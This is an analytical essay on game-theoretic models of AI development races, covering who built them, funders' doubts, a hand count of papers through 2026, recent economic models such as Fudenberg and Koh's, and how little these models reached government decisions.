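Allan Dafoe, one of the three modellers behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre that began at the University of Oxford. In 2020 he estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from its by-products, such as trained people, professional networks and experts whom decision-makers trust. He thought a common view, which he called the product model, left out most of this value. In that model, research is valuable because it answers a specific question, as vaccine research does when it yields a vaccine.

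Dafoe gave international control of nuclear weapons as an example. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped scientists such as Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race early. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, technical details, allies' interests and the personalities involved. Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, though people who had tried to write one would be better prepared to help when the time came.

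If a race model is judged as a product, its value lies in the advice it gives, and the Oxford model's advice was either familiar or hard to apply. Under Dafoe's other standard, a model could succeed if the people who built it later advised governments or companies well, even if no official ever heard of the model. Modellers' moves to applied work would then be a benefit of the research.

Dafoe kept the main point of the theory of races. In the same essay, he restated it without equations and argued that competition can also erode other things people value, such as privacy and equality.

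The funders worried instead about which goals to pursue. Luke Muehlhauser ran AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he explained that it was hard to choose "intermediate goals", meaning achievements that would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI. He defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower standards. Faster AI development might help by making economies grow, or might do harm by leaving less time for safety work.

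He called this problem sign uncertainty and gave an example of how it affects a funder's decision. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but a funder with better options will turn it down.

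The answers from race models depended on quantities nobody could measure, so a funder who wanted to know whether a policy would help or harm would often have got both answers, depending on the values assumed, even though the models seem suited to the problem.

In 2021 Muehlhauser described the shortage as a lack of "strategic clarity". He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, possibly less than a few years earlier. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. He warned that several people, himself included, had tried to settle such questions by research without clear success. He thought most people who wanted to try should first study many topics and work in a government or a leading AI company, preferably both.

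Muehlhauser also listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative: work on when powerful AI might arrive, work on the chip supply chain, and Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy of emulated human minds. He listed no race models. The Oxford report was too old to qualify, but its 2016 journal version and the evolutionary models of 2019 and 2020 were recent enough. Still, one funder's list is weak evidence about a whole field. A reader also objected to his pessimism at the time, arguing that it was too early to call the work intractable because hardly anyone had tried the obvious steps, such as mapping possible futures or comparing a range of strategies.

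Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of grants gives only a rough idea of what it supported instead. The list has 37 grants with some connection to AI governance, and Open Philanthropy estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to that subject. Fourteen of the 22 date from 2020 and eight from 2015 to 2019. Of the 14, one went to GovAI and six went to the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all of which advise American officials. The list gives no amounts, and Open Philanthropy cautioned that its spending varied greatly from year to year.

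Open Philanthropy also described the kind of success it hoped for, using a story it offered as an inspiration and not as a template for AI. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two foundations paid for a study of the immediate problem of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The president of one foundation arranged a meeting at which Ash Carter and his co-authors presented the study to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped to draft the law that paid for dismantling thousands of warheads.

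By 2022 Sam Clarke had drawn up a spectrum of work in the field for newcomers. It starts with strategy research, which looks for the right high-level goals, followed by tactics research, which looks for plans to reach them. It continues through policy development and advocacy to implementation by civil servants or companies. Clarke's example of tactics research was the windfall clause, whose aims include weakening the incentive to race. The clause had therefore moved an idea from the race models one step along the spectrum. Clarke also stressed that knowledge flows back to researchers, who need to know which proposals are politically possible.

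He guessed that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. In a group that small, a line of research could end if three or four people left. This makes the view that the researchers moved to applied work more plausible than it would be for an established discipline.

### What the field asked itself in late 2022

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and other organisations, ran a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy to improve strategic clarity. It wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about the subject, and 107 (47%) replied.

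The survey asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. It listed 53 possible intermediate goals, asked how respondents would feel about funding each, and invited them to suggest others. It explained intermediate goals by analogy with developing better malaria vaccines, which is more specific than improving health but less specific than a particular project. It also asked how likely respondents thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

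Rethink Priorities shared its summary of the results only with readers who requested it. The public description shows that experts still disagreed enough about basic goals that a funder paid to survey them. It does not show whether they wanted more formal modelling or less.

The survey also closed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. One of the survey's organisers wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and later events had opened several "policy windows", moments when governments are ready to act, and that the report might now seem to have odd omissions. So the field was still debating its goals when demand for practical advice rose sharply.

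### Where the modellers went

If the explanation is right, the people who built race models should have left for applied jobs. The careers of four of them are easy to follow through GovAI's *Team* page, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* page, and the CVs on Han's and Emery-Xu's websites.

| Modeller | Post around the time of the models | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Director of GovAI, Oxford | Google DeepMind, from 2021 |
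| Robert Trager | Professor of political science, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Oxford, as co-director of a centre on AI governance |
| Nicholas Emery-Xu | Doctoral student in economics, UCLA | Research mainly on computing and productivity |
| The Anh Han | Lecturer, then reader, in computer science, Teesside University | Professor at Teesside, from 2021 |

Only Dafoe fits the simple version of the explanation, and he fits it imperfectly. He joined Google's AI company DeepMind in 2021, but his name is on the November 2022 draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In a comment under his 2020 essay, he recommended the work on race models of "Robert Trager, formerly myself, and others" and linked to the July 2022 version of the same paper, so he was calling himself a former modeller at about the time it came out. The research probably dates from before his move, since Emery-Xu was working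 on it as Trager's assistant in 2020 and 2021.

Trager stayed in universities but changed his subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists 28 of his publications between July 2023 and April 2026. Only one, a November 2023 article with Emery-Xu and Park on what rivals know about each other, has a title that indicates a race model. The 24 later publications cover topics such as cloud companies as regulators, risk thresholds, a United Nations scientific panel, and how countries could verify one another's compliance with an AI agreement. He also regularly advises governments and companies.

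Some of this applied work addresses questions that arise from race models. Verification is the clearest case, because Abraham and colleagues also concluded from their RAND game that countries need it. A researcher who accepts that conclusion has more reason to study how an inspector could check a data centre than to prove the need for verification again. Trager has not said publicly that this was his reasoning, but the order of his publications is consistent with it.

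Emery-Xu's career shows an ordinary change of topic for a doctoral student in economics, not a move into policy. According to his CV, he presented an early version of the article on information at GovAI in September 2021, more than two years before a journal published it. At the time, he was also studying the economics of computing with a research group at MIT. In *Publications*, he lists 2025 papers on cloud computing and on how slower improvement in chips affects productivity, and a 2024 article with Trager on the international governance of AI.

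His CV also counts against the idea that funders abandoned race modelling. Open Philanthropy gave him $150,000 in early-career funding, with $48,000 in 2021 and $51,000 in each of the next two years. The money was general support rather than payment for a particular model, but Open Philanthropy was funding a race modeller in the same period that it complained about the lack of strategic clarity.

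Han has kept modelling at Teesside, where he has worked since October 2014 and became a professor in May 2021. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Anh Han*, his group's work on AI races belongs to a project funded by the institute's 2018 grants. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) described races as one of two main strands of his recent research, the other being the number of equilibria in randomly generated games. Teesside lists AI race modelling among the topics for which he is seeking doctoral students, and the laboratory race experiment he ran with Fernández Domingos appeared in 2026.

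Armstrong and Bostrom, who helped create the Oxford model, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. That was more than ten years after their report appeared, so the closure cannot explain why officials made no use of the model in the 2010s. Of the modellers who wrote about companies, Brundage and Hadfield did move towards practical policy tools, with the 2024 paper on compute.

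### Better jobs or disappointment

Researchers can leave a subject because something else attracts them or because they have lost faith in it. Dafoe is the only source that documents the first reason for the race modellers, and no source documents the second.

He explained his move in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers. Before joining DeepMind, he had informally advised Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Shane Legg, one of its founders. He thought he could do more inside the company, where he would understand the decisions it faced and could advise more of the people making them. He had concluded from history that much depends on who is present at critical moments and what ideas they bring. He also admired Hassabis and Legg for their judgement and concern for safety.

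His team there tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when they will arrive, and advises on regulation, which has little to do with game-theoretic equilibria. The team also helped produce the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how Google manages extreme risks from its most advanced models. In the interview he agreed that GovAI had been doing well when he left, and he did not mention disappointment with race models.

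He may have given a more positive account because the organisation interviewing him promotes careers of this kind and had received grants from Open Philanthropy partly for that purpose. But that funding also supports the idea that jobs drew people away. Funders paid for scholarships, career advice and training intended to place people where decisions were made, and several organisers took such jobs. According to GovAI, Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead the centre, went on to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister.

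There is less evidence of disappointment. Muehlhauser doubted that strategy research was producing results, but he was a funder writing about the whole field. Dafoe's prediction that early blueprints would fail is stronger evidence, and he made it about a year before he changed jobs, but he was objecting to detailed plans rather than stylised models. In 2022 he, Trager, Stafford, Emery-Xu and Paolo Bova were still working on a model of whether safety research makes AI safer. They also built a web application that let others try out different numbers in the model, which suggests they had not given up on race models.

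Researchers rarely announce that their earlier work was a dead end, particularly when they still work with their coauthors, so the lack of such statements is weak evidence that nobody felt that way. Trager's publications are equally consistent with losing interest in models and with thinking the models had served their purpose.

### Fewer papers or less influence

The departure of researchers easily explains why a group publishes fewer models, but not as easily why officials ignored the models that already existed. The Oxford report had been available for about eight years when Dafoe left GovAI, and the three researchers who wrote it did not need his help to explain it. During those years, the people who understood race models worked at universities and research institutes, where officials could have asked them.

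The moves should also have helped the models' ideas spread, since researchers who build race models and then advise companies or governments bring those ideas with them. The concept test asks whether officials have adopted the models' ideas, and Trager and Dafoe are the sort of people one would expect to pass them on. But the ideas they pass on may not come from the models. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition pushes societies to adopt technologies they might otherwise have refused, as Japan discovered when American steamships arrived in 1853. He developed that argument in his doctoral research in the early 2010s, from the history of technology rather than game theory.

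The evidence better fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which the modellers with access to decision-makers turned to other subjects and the most persistent modeller had little such access. Han's CV lists only university posts, and his group developed its models as contributions to the study of cooperation. Meanwhile, Trager was advising governments and writing about thresholds and verification. On this account, officials did meet people who knew race models, but they discussed other subjects.

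That doesn't explain why the researchers had turned to other subjects. If officials had been asking for equilibria, advisers who could supply them would have had good reason to do so. If officials instead wanted policy tools they could use, researchers seeking influence would have worked on those, and their careers would have followed the same pattern. The moves would then be as much a result of officials' indifference to the models as a cause of it. The RAND model offers a partial check, because RAND is an institute that officials already consult. If a lack of advocates were the main obstacle, the model should have had an easier reception than a report from a philosophy institute in Oxford.

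## Whether race modelling declined after 2020

RAND published its race model in 2025, which fits badly with the common account that researchers lost interest in such models after about 2020. "Decline" could also mean that researchers write fewer race models, that the models make up a smaller share of research on AI governance, or that they appear where officials do not look.

### A hand count

Race models have to be found by hand, through searches and the papers' reference lists. This count includes any paper that sets out a mathematical model of rivals competing to build powerful AI, and counts it once, in the year of its earliest known version. It excludes prose essays, reviews, and experiments that reuse an existing model, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and the study by Pham and colleagues.

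The Oxford report of 2013 is the only entry until 2018, when Naudé and Dimitri modelled how taxes and public procurement could make a race safer. *To regulate or not* followed in 2019, and Han et al. and Cimpeanu et al. extended it in 2020. The entries for 2021 are *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and Trager et al.'s model of the trade-off between safety and performance.

Researchers in GovAI's circle produced three models in 2022: *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager), *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager) and *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Jensen and colleagues added another in February 2023. The count includes no papers from 2024 and two from 2025, by RAND and Tan.

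Seven papers date from 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* appeared in May. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) was RAND's second model, this time of a series of moves by the United States and China. The others are *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

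| Period | Race models | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 1 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| 2017–2020 | 4 | Evolutionary game theorists (3) |
| 2021–2024 | 6 | Trager and his co-authors (5) |
| 2025–2026 | 9 | University economists and political scientists (4), RAND (2) |

Fifteen of the 20 papers date from after 2020. Three borderline cases would not change this pattern. Askell and colleagues wrote down payoffs in 2019, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lists their paper among works that develop no formal model. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) is a draft student thesis with two models. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is a forum post with sliders for readers to enter their own estimates.

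The count is certainly too low. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a March 2026 review, cites nine works as part of an "emerging body" of models of AI development and regulation, and some of them are probably race models missing from the table. The rise at the end may also be exaggerated, because recent papers are easier to find and models have become easier to write. For example, the economist Li Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code for *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

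Few, if any, race models appeared between February 2023 and 2025. Trager had co-written five of the six models from 2021 to 2024, so new modelling nearly stopped when he turned to verification and thresholds. During this period the United States issued its executive order on AI and the European Union passed the AI Act.

### A small share of a growing field

Even when the number of race models was not falling, they were a small part of the research on governing AI. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review written soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, has one short subsection on models and wargames. Six of the review's more than 360 notes are for the lines on technology races and the trade-off between safety and performance. Notes are a crude measure, since one note can cite several works, and by its own estimate the review covers at most about 70% of the research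 on many of its topics.

The share of formal models has likely fallen, but this is unproven because nobody seems to have measured it at an earlier date. Formal models did not dominate before 2020 either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* names four works on AI competition from 2018 to 2020 that contain no formal model, and the count for the same years includes four that do.

The review found that the field had produced more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. On that evidence, race models had lost ground mainly to other ways of describing the problem, such as forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and studies of past technologies, rather than to policy proposals.

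### The slow path to print

The article on what rivals know about each other shows how long a race model could take to become citable.

| Date | The article | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Emery-Xu presents an early version at GovAI | |
| June 2022 | Working paper, marked "Preliminary draft: Do not cite" | |
| 7 October 2022 | | United States restricts chip exports to China |
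| 30 October 2023 | | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 17 November 2023 | *Journal of Conflict Resolution* publishes it online | |
| 2024 | It appears in a journal issue | European Union passes the AI Act |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes the executive order |

Emery and colleagues' model was available in draft four months before the chip controls, but the citable version came out 18 days after the executive order. The draft already contained the main conclusion, that openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads decide the race.

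The paper's presentation changed more than its conclusion between the draft and the journal version. The draft had "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in its title and discussed firms as well as states. Emery-Xu and colleagues called the journal version *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and its abstract concerns states and "a powerful, dangerous new military technology". The new framing probably suited a journal about conflict, but an official searching for work on AI would have been less likely to find the paper.

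Stafford and Trager asked readers not to cite or distribute their draft without permission, although it contained one of the more practical ideas in the literature. They modelled a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares its other discoveries in return.

Paying the laggard to stay out does not work in the model. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard refuses the deal because it foresees this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. It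 can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* was also slow to reach a journal. Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a working paper in September 2026, nearly four years after its November 2022 draft.

Such notices are ordinary academic caution, and officials could still read a draft on a public website. But a civil servant who respected the notice could not name the paper in an official document, which made the citation test almost impossible to pass. The delays explain little about the older models, however, which were public from the start.

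### Economists take up the subject

Most of the new models of 2026 appeared directly as working papers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn released theirs through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main outlet for working papers by American economists. Firms in their model divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split into more firms, more of the resources go to speed, and past a critical market size the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

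The University of Chicago's public policy school promoted the paper in June as relevant to policymakers (UChicago Harris, 2026). Bueno de Mesquita is the school's dean, so the promotion is not evidence of government demand, but few earlier race models were promoted by a policy school.

Kapelko built directly on Tan's "suicide region" with a model in which a broker pairs AI companies for joint projects, charges them a fee and spends it on safety research. The region eventually closes, provided the safety research does not also make AI more capable too quickly.

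Gan's paper, dated November 2026, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

To explain the difference, Gan calculates when a company would accept a month's delay. Waiting reduces the value of the company's prize by 0.25%, and the company counts only a third of the danger it adds because its two rivals bear the rest. It therefore accepts the delay only if the industry's cumulative hazard falls by at least 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percentage points. At the racing pace, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 points. Impatience and shared risk therefore explain only part of the speed, and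 competition for the prize must explain the rest.

The calculation is clear, but Gan's assumptions partly determine the contest's role. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that the companies put half their compute into research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed pace. As Gan says, the numbers illustrate a scenario and are not measurements.

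Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if every company raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the modelled risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. In the early 2020s, race models took longer to be published in a journal than Gan took to apply this one to the accord.

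### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September 2026, presents the most developed of the new models. Drew Fudenberg of MIT, who co-wrote a 1983 paper on patent races, wrote it with Andrew Koh of Columbia University.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk grows, or at least does not shrink, with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for ever. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

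e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 12% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 6%, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 10% a year and that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. In years of current profit, pacing for ever is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3, and racing for ever is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + yearly risk).

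| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 4.5% | 11.8 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% | 8.3 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the three regions are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

which are 3% and 6% here. Below the lower boundary, pacing cannot last. A firm that races from the threshold is always at the front, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. It can guarantee itself 16.7 and will not settle for 14.3.

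Between the boundaries, both firms prefer pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. If its rival always races, a leader that slows down gets only a short period of safety, which ends when the rival catches up.

Above the upper boundary, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because the risk it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up. But "pacing only" does not guarantee safety. If the firms start far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

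When risk rises with distance, the paper replaces the constant risk with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising risk. Patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race, so patience favours pacing.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from one half to three quarters in the example, the boundaries fall to 1.5% and 3%, and a yearly risk of 4.5% moves from the middle region to the last. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reached the less reassuring conclusion that safer technology can tempt states to use it.

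### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use models internally before they release them. The paper represents this with a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it. In this setup, only deployed capability earns profits, causes danger and is visible to the rival.

In the middle region, each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races for ever once it finds that the rival has cheated. If detection takes a period L, a firm that cheats builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and keeps that lead. Firms therefore keep pacing only if L is below a limit, which the paper finds by setting the value of cheating equal to the value of pacing.

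In the example, that limit is about nine years when the yearly risk is 4.5%, and about one year when it is 3.2%, just above the lower boundary. Profits in AI may respond much faster than the example assumes. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would fall to about eleven months and five weeks respectively. Secrecy matters only when the risk is in the middle region, because pacing fails at lower risks whatever the delay and survives any delay at higher ones.

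Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator.

Their earlier paper gives a more complicated account of transparency. It opens with the January 2026 World Economic Forum, where Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, each said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops.

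If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, it is an equilibrium for both firms to stop at once, but also for both to race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has a reason to let the rival stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection restores the safe equilibrium. The two papers, published eight weeks apart, therefore have different implications for a modest increase in transparency, partly because they differ on whether a firm that stops can start again.

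### An answer to the calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September Amodei argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the largest companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites this debate in its opening paragraph and examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

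In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race depends on how large they think the risk is compared with the profits they would give up by slowing down. When the risk is in the middle range, a public promise to slow down could matter, because each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the risk is lower, such promises have no effect. In the model's example, both firms would still race at a yearly risk of 2%, which adds up to an 18% chance of disaster within a decade. The public might find that risk intolerable, but the firms in the model lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

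The paper does not estimate which region the industry is in, so it cannot settle whether voluntary pacing would work. It also models only two firms and assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do. A third company that refused to join, or a cut in safety budgets, would change the problem.

### For whom modelling dwindled

"Dwindled" is accurate for the group around GovAI and Trager. They wrote most of the new race models of the early 2020s, but the count includes none by them after February 2023. They also had the closest contact with officials, so people in AI policy could reasonably have concluded that race modelling as a whole had declined.

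The decline is less clear among evolutionary game theorists. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) and a 2023 overview by Han each had a section on AI races, and Han's race experiment followed in 2026. But the two overviews mostly restated models from 2019 and 2020, so this group may also have produced fewer new models.

Race modelling did not decline among economists, whose work on AI races mostly dates from 2026. This work only partly continues the earlier research. Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh cite the Oxford model, but neither discusses the evolutionary models in its review of earlier work. Stafford and Trager had already objected to the evolutionary approach in 2022, because it does not model the players' strategic choices and lets a selection process weed out unsafe developers. In their own model, one player's failure also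 harms the others.

Officials writing AI rules in late 2023 would have found few new race models and several drafts marked not for citation. By autumn 2026, they could read a model of a proposal within weeks of its announcement, though usually before any journal had reviewed the model.

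## How far the models reached officials, and what reached them instead

At least one series of documents written for governments cites race models. Experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence on AI risks in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026). Both reports cite the Oxford model and the same two works by Han's group, and the second also cites *To regulate or not*.

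### Citations and decisions

The experts used the models to support modest points. In 2025 they cited the Oxford model for the claim that a developer may find it hard to commit alone to strict safety standards, because this might put it at a competitive disadvantage. In 2026 they cited it for the similar claim that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their AI development if they think others are not doing the same. Neither passage uses the model's formulas or its advice about enmity. In the 2025 edition, the experts also noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and they relied on economic theory and research on other industries, such as airlines.

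The International AI Safety Report's citations of the models pass the citation test, but only weakly. The result depends on whom the experts were acting for. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on a law blog, the 2026 edition had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. More than 100 experts wrote it, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. Only a handful of the more than 1,100 references in each edition are to the models. These citations show that scientists who advise governments knew the models, but not that any official read one.

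Han's group wrote three of the four works, and Han has held only university posts. A race model can therefore appear in a document of this kind without an advocate in government. This is weak evidence against the view that the models had little influence because their builders moved to other work.

The 2026 edition also lists 21 methods for identifying and assessing AI risks, including scenario planning and structured surveys of experts, but no game-theoretic models. This omission is weak evidence that the models had little influence, because the edition describes its lists as not exhaustive and most of the methods assess a particular AI system, whereas race models describe developers' incentives.

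No known statute, executive order, impact assessment or parliamentary report cites a race model, but a search for citations can miss a model's influence. Statutes and executive orders rarely cite research. Search engines index the annexes of long government documents poorly, and a search in English will miss most Chinese and many European sources. Governments do not publish most of their internal briefings, and an official who got an idea from talking to Trager, who regularly advises governments, would have had no paper to cite.

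The models do worse on the test of whether they influenced decisions. No published briefing, testimony or memoir links a government decision to one of them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how recent American decisions have mostly gone against the modellers' advice. President Trump revoked the Biden order, told officials to change policies that might hold AI back, and six months later released an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. There is also no sign that any government studied a model and then rejected the modellers' advice.

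### Where "race to the bottom" came from

The concept test is harder to apply because officials and their advisers use one idea that is central to the models. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a "race to the bottom" in its glossary as a competition in which companies or nations put rapid AI development ahead of safety, and it cites two works by Han's group when discussing the idea.

Their argument would stand without those works, because it rests on the ordinary economics of winner-takes-all markets. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a query is thought to cost a few cents, so a company that takes the lead can serve a very large market cheaply while the runner-up struggles. If skipping some safety tests could win the lead, a company has a strong reason to skip them. But the experts also point out that a company can lose its customers' trust by releasing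 a risky product, which the simplest race models leave out.

The phrase "race to the bottom" is also older than the models. The experts cite an article on trade and pollution standards with the phrase in its title, published in 1999, 14 years before the Oxford report. Askell and colleagues credited a 2016 paper with pointing out that responsible AI development could fall victim to such a race, and the Oxford model appeared in a journal that same year. Modellers may therefore have helped to bring the phrase into discussions of AI.

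AI companies adopted the idea early. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote about the Oxford argument, so they could have carried the idea from research into the company. No comparable route into a government is documented.

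No official is known to have spoken of enmity between AI programmes, or of a "dilemma zone" or "suicide region". Because the modellers coined these terms, hearing them from an official would be better evidence of the models' influence.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a more recent paper, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to persuade people who want the United States to race. They accept the main assumption behind racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that if governments believe this, racing creates the threat it is meant to prevent.

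The first danger is war, because a country that expects its rival to dominate it permanently has a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose its government thinks the rival's programme has a 60% chance of success and that war would be half as bad as permanent domination. War then looks like the lesser evil, but it would not at a 40% chance. The case for attacking therefore grows stronger as the leader's programme becomes more convincing. The second danger is that hurried developers lose control of their systems. The third is that the race undermines liberal democracy even in the winning country, because whoever controls the technology would hold enormous power.

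Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma (another name for the coordination game) and that cooperation is possible. Their argument requires very little mathematics and concerns an official's own country rather than humanity in general.

The conclusion reached at least one Washington publication. In *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye noted that the pair "used game theory" and had found an AI race more dangerous to international stability than the nuclear one. He gave them a single paragraph, and believed that the United States could and should lead, with China close behind. Laye is not an official, so the piece passes none of the three tests, but it brought the conclusion to readers who would probably never have opened a paper on game theory.

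### A deterrence doctrine

Most of Laye's article was about another paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each country holds back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks that spoil the training of the country's models and, in the extreme, attack its data centres.

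In race-model terms, sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. In the careful-or-hasty game, being the only hasty player is worth 4 and mutual care is worth 3. If sabotage succeeds with probability p and leaves the hasty player with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − p). That is less than 3 when p is above 25%, so care becomes the best reply to care. Nobody can measure p for a real data centre any better than they can measure enmity, so the doctrine has the same weakness as the race models.

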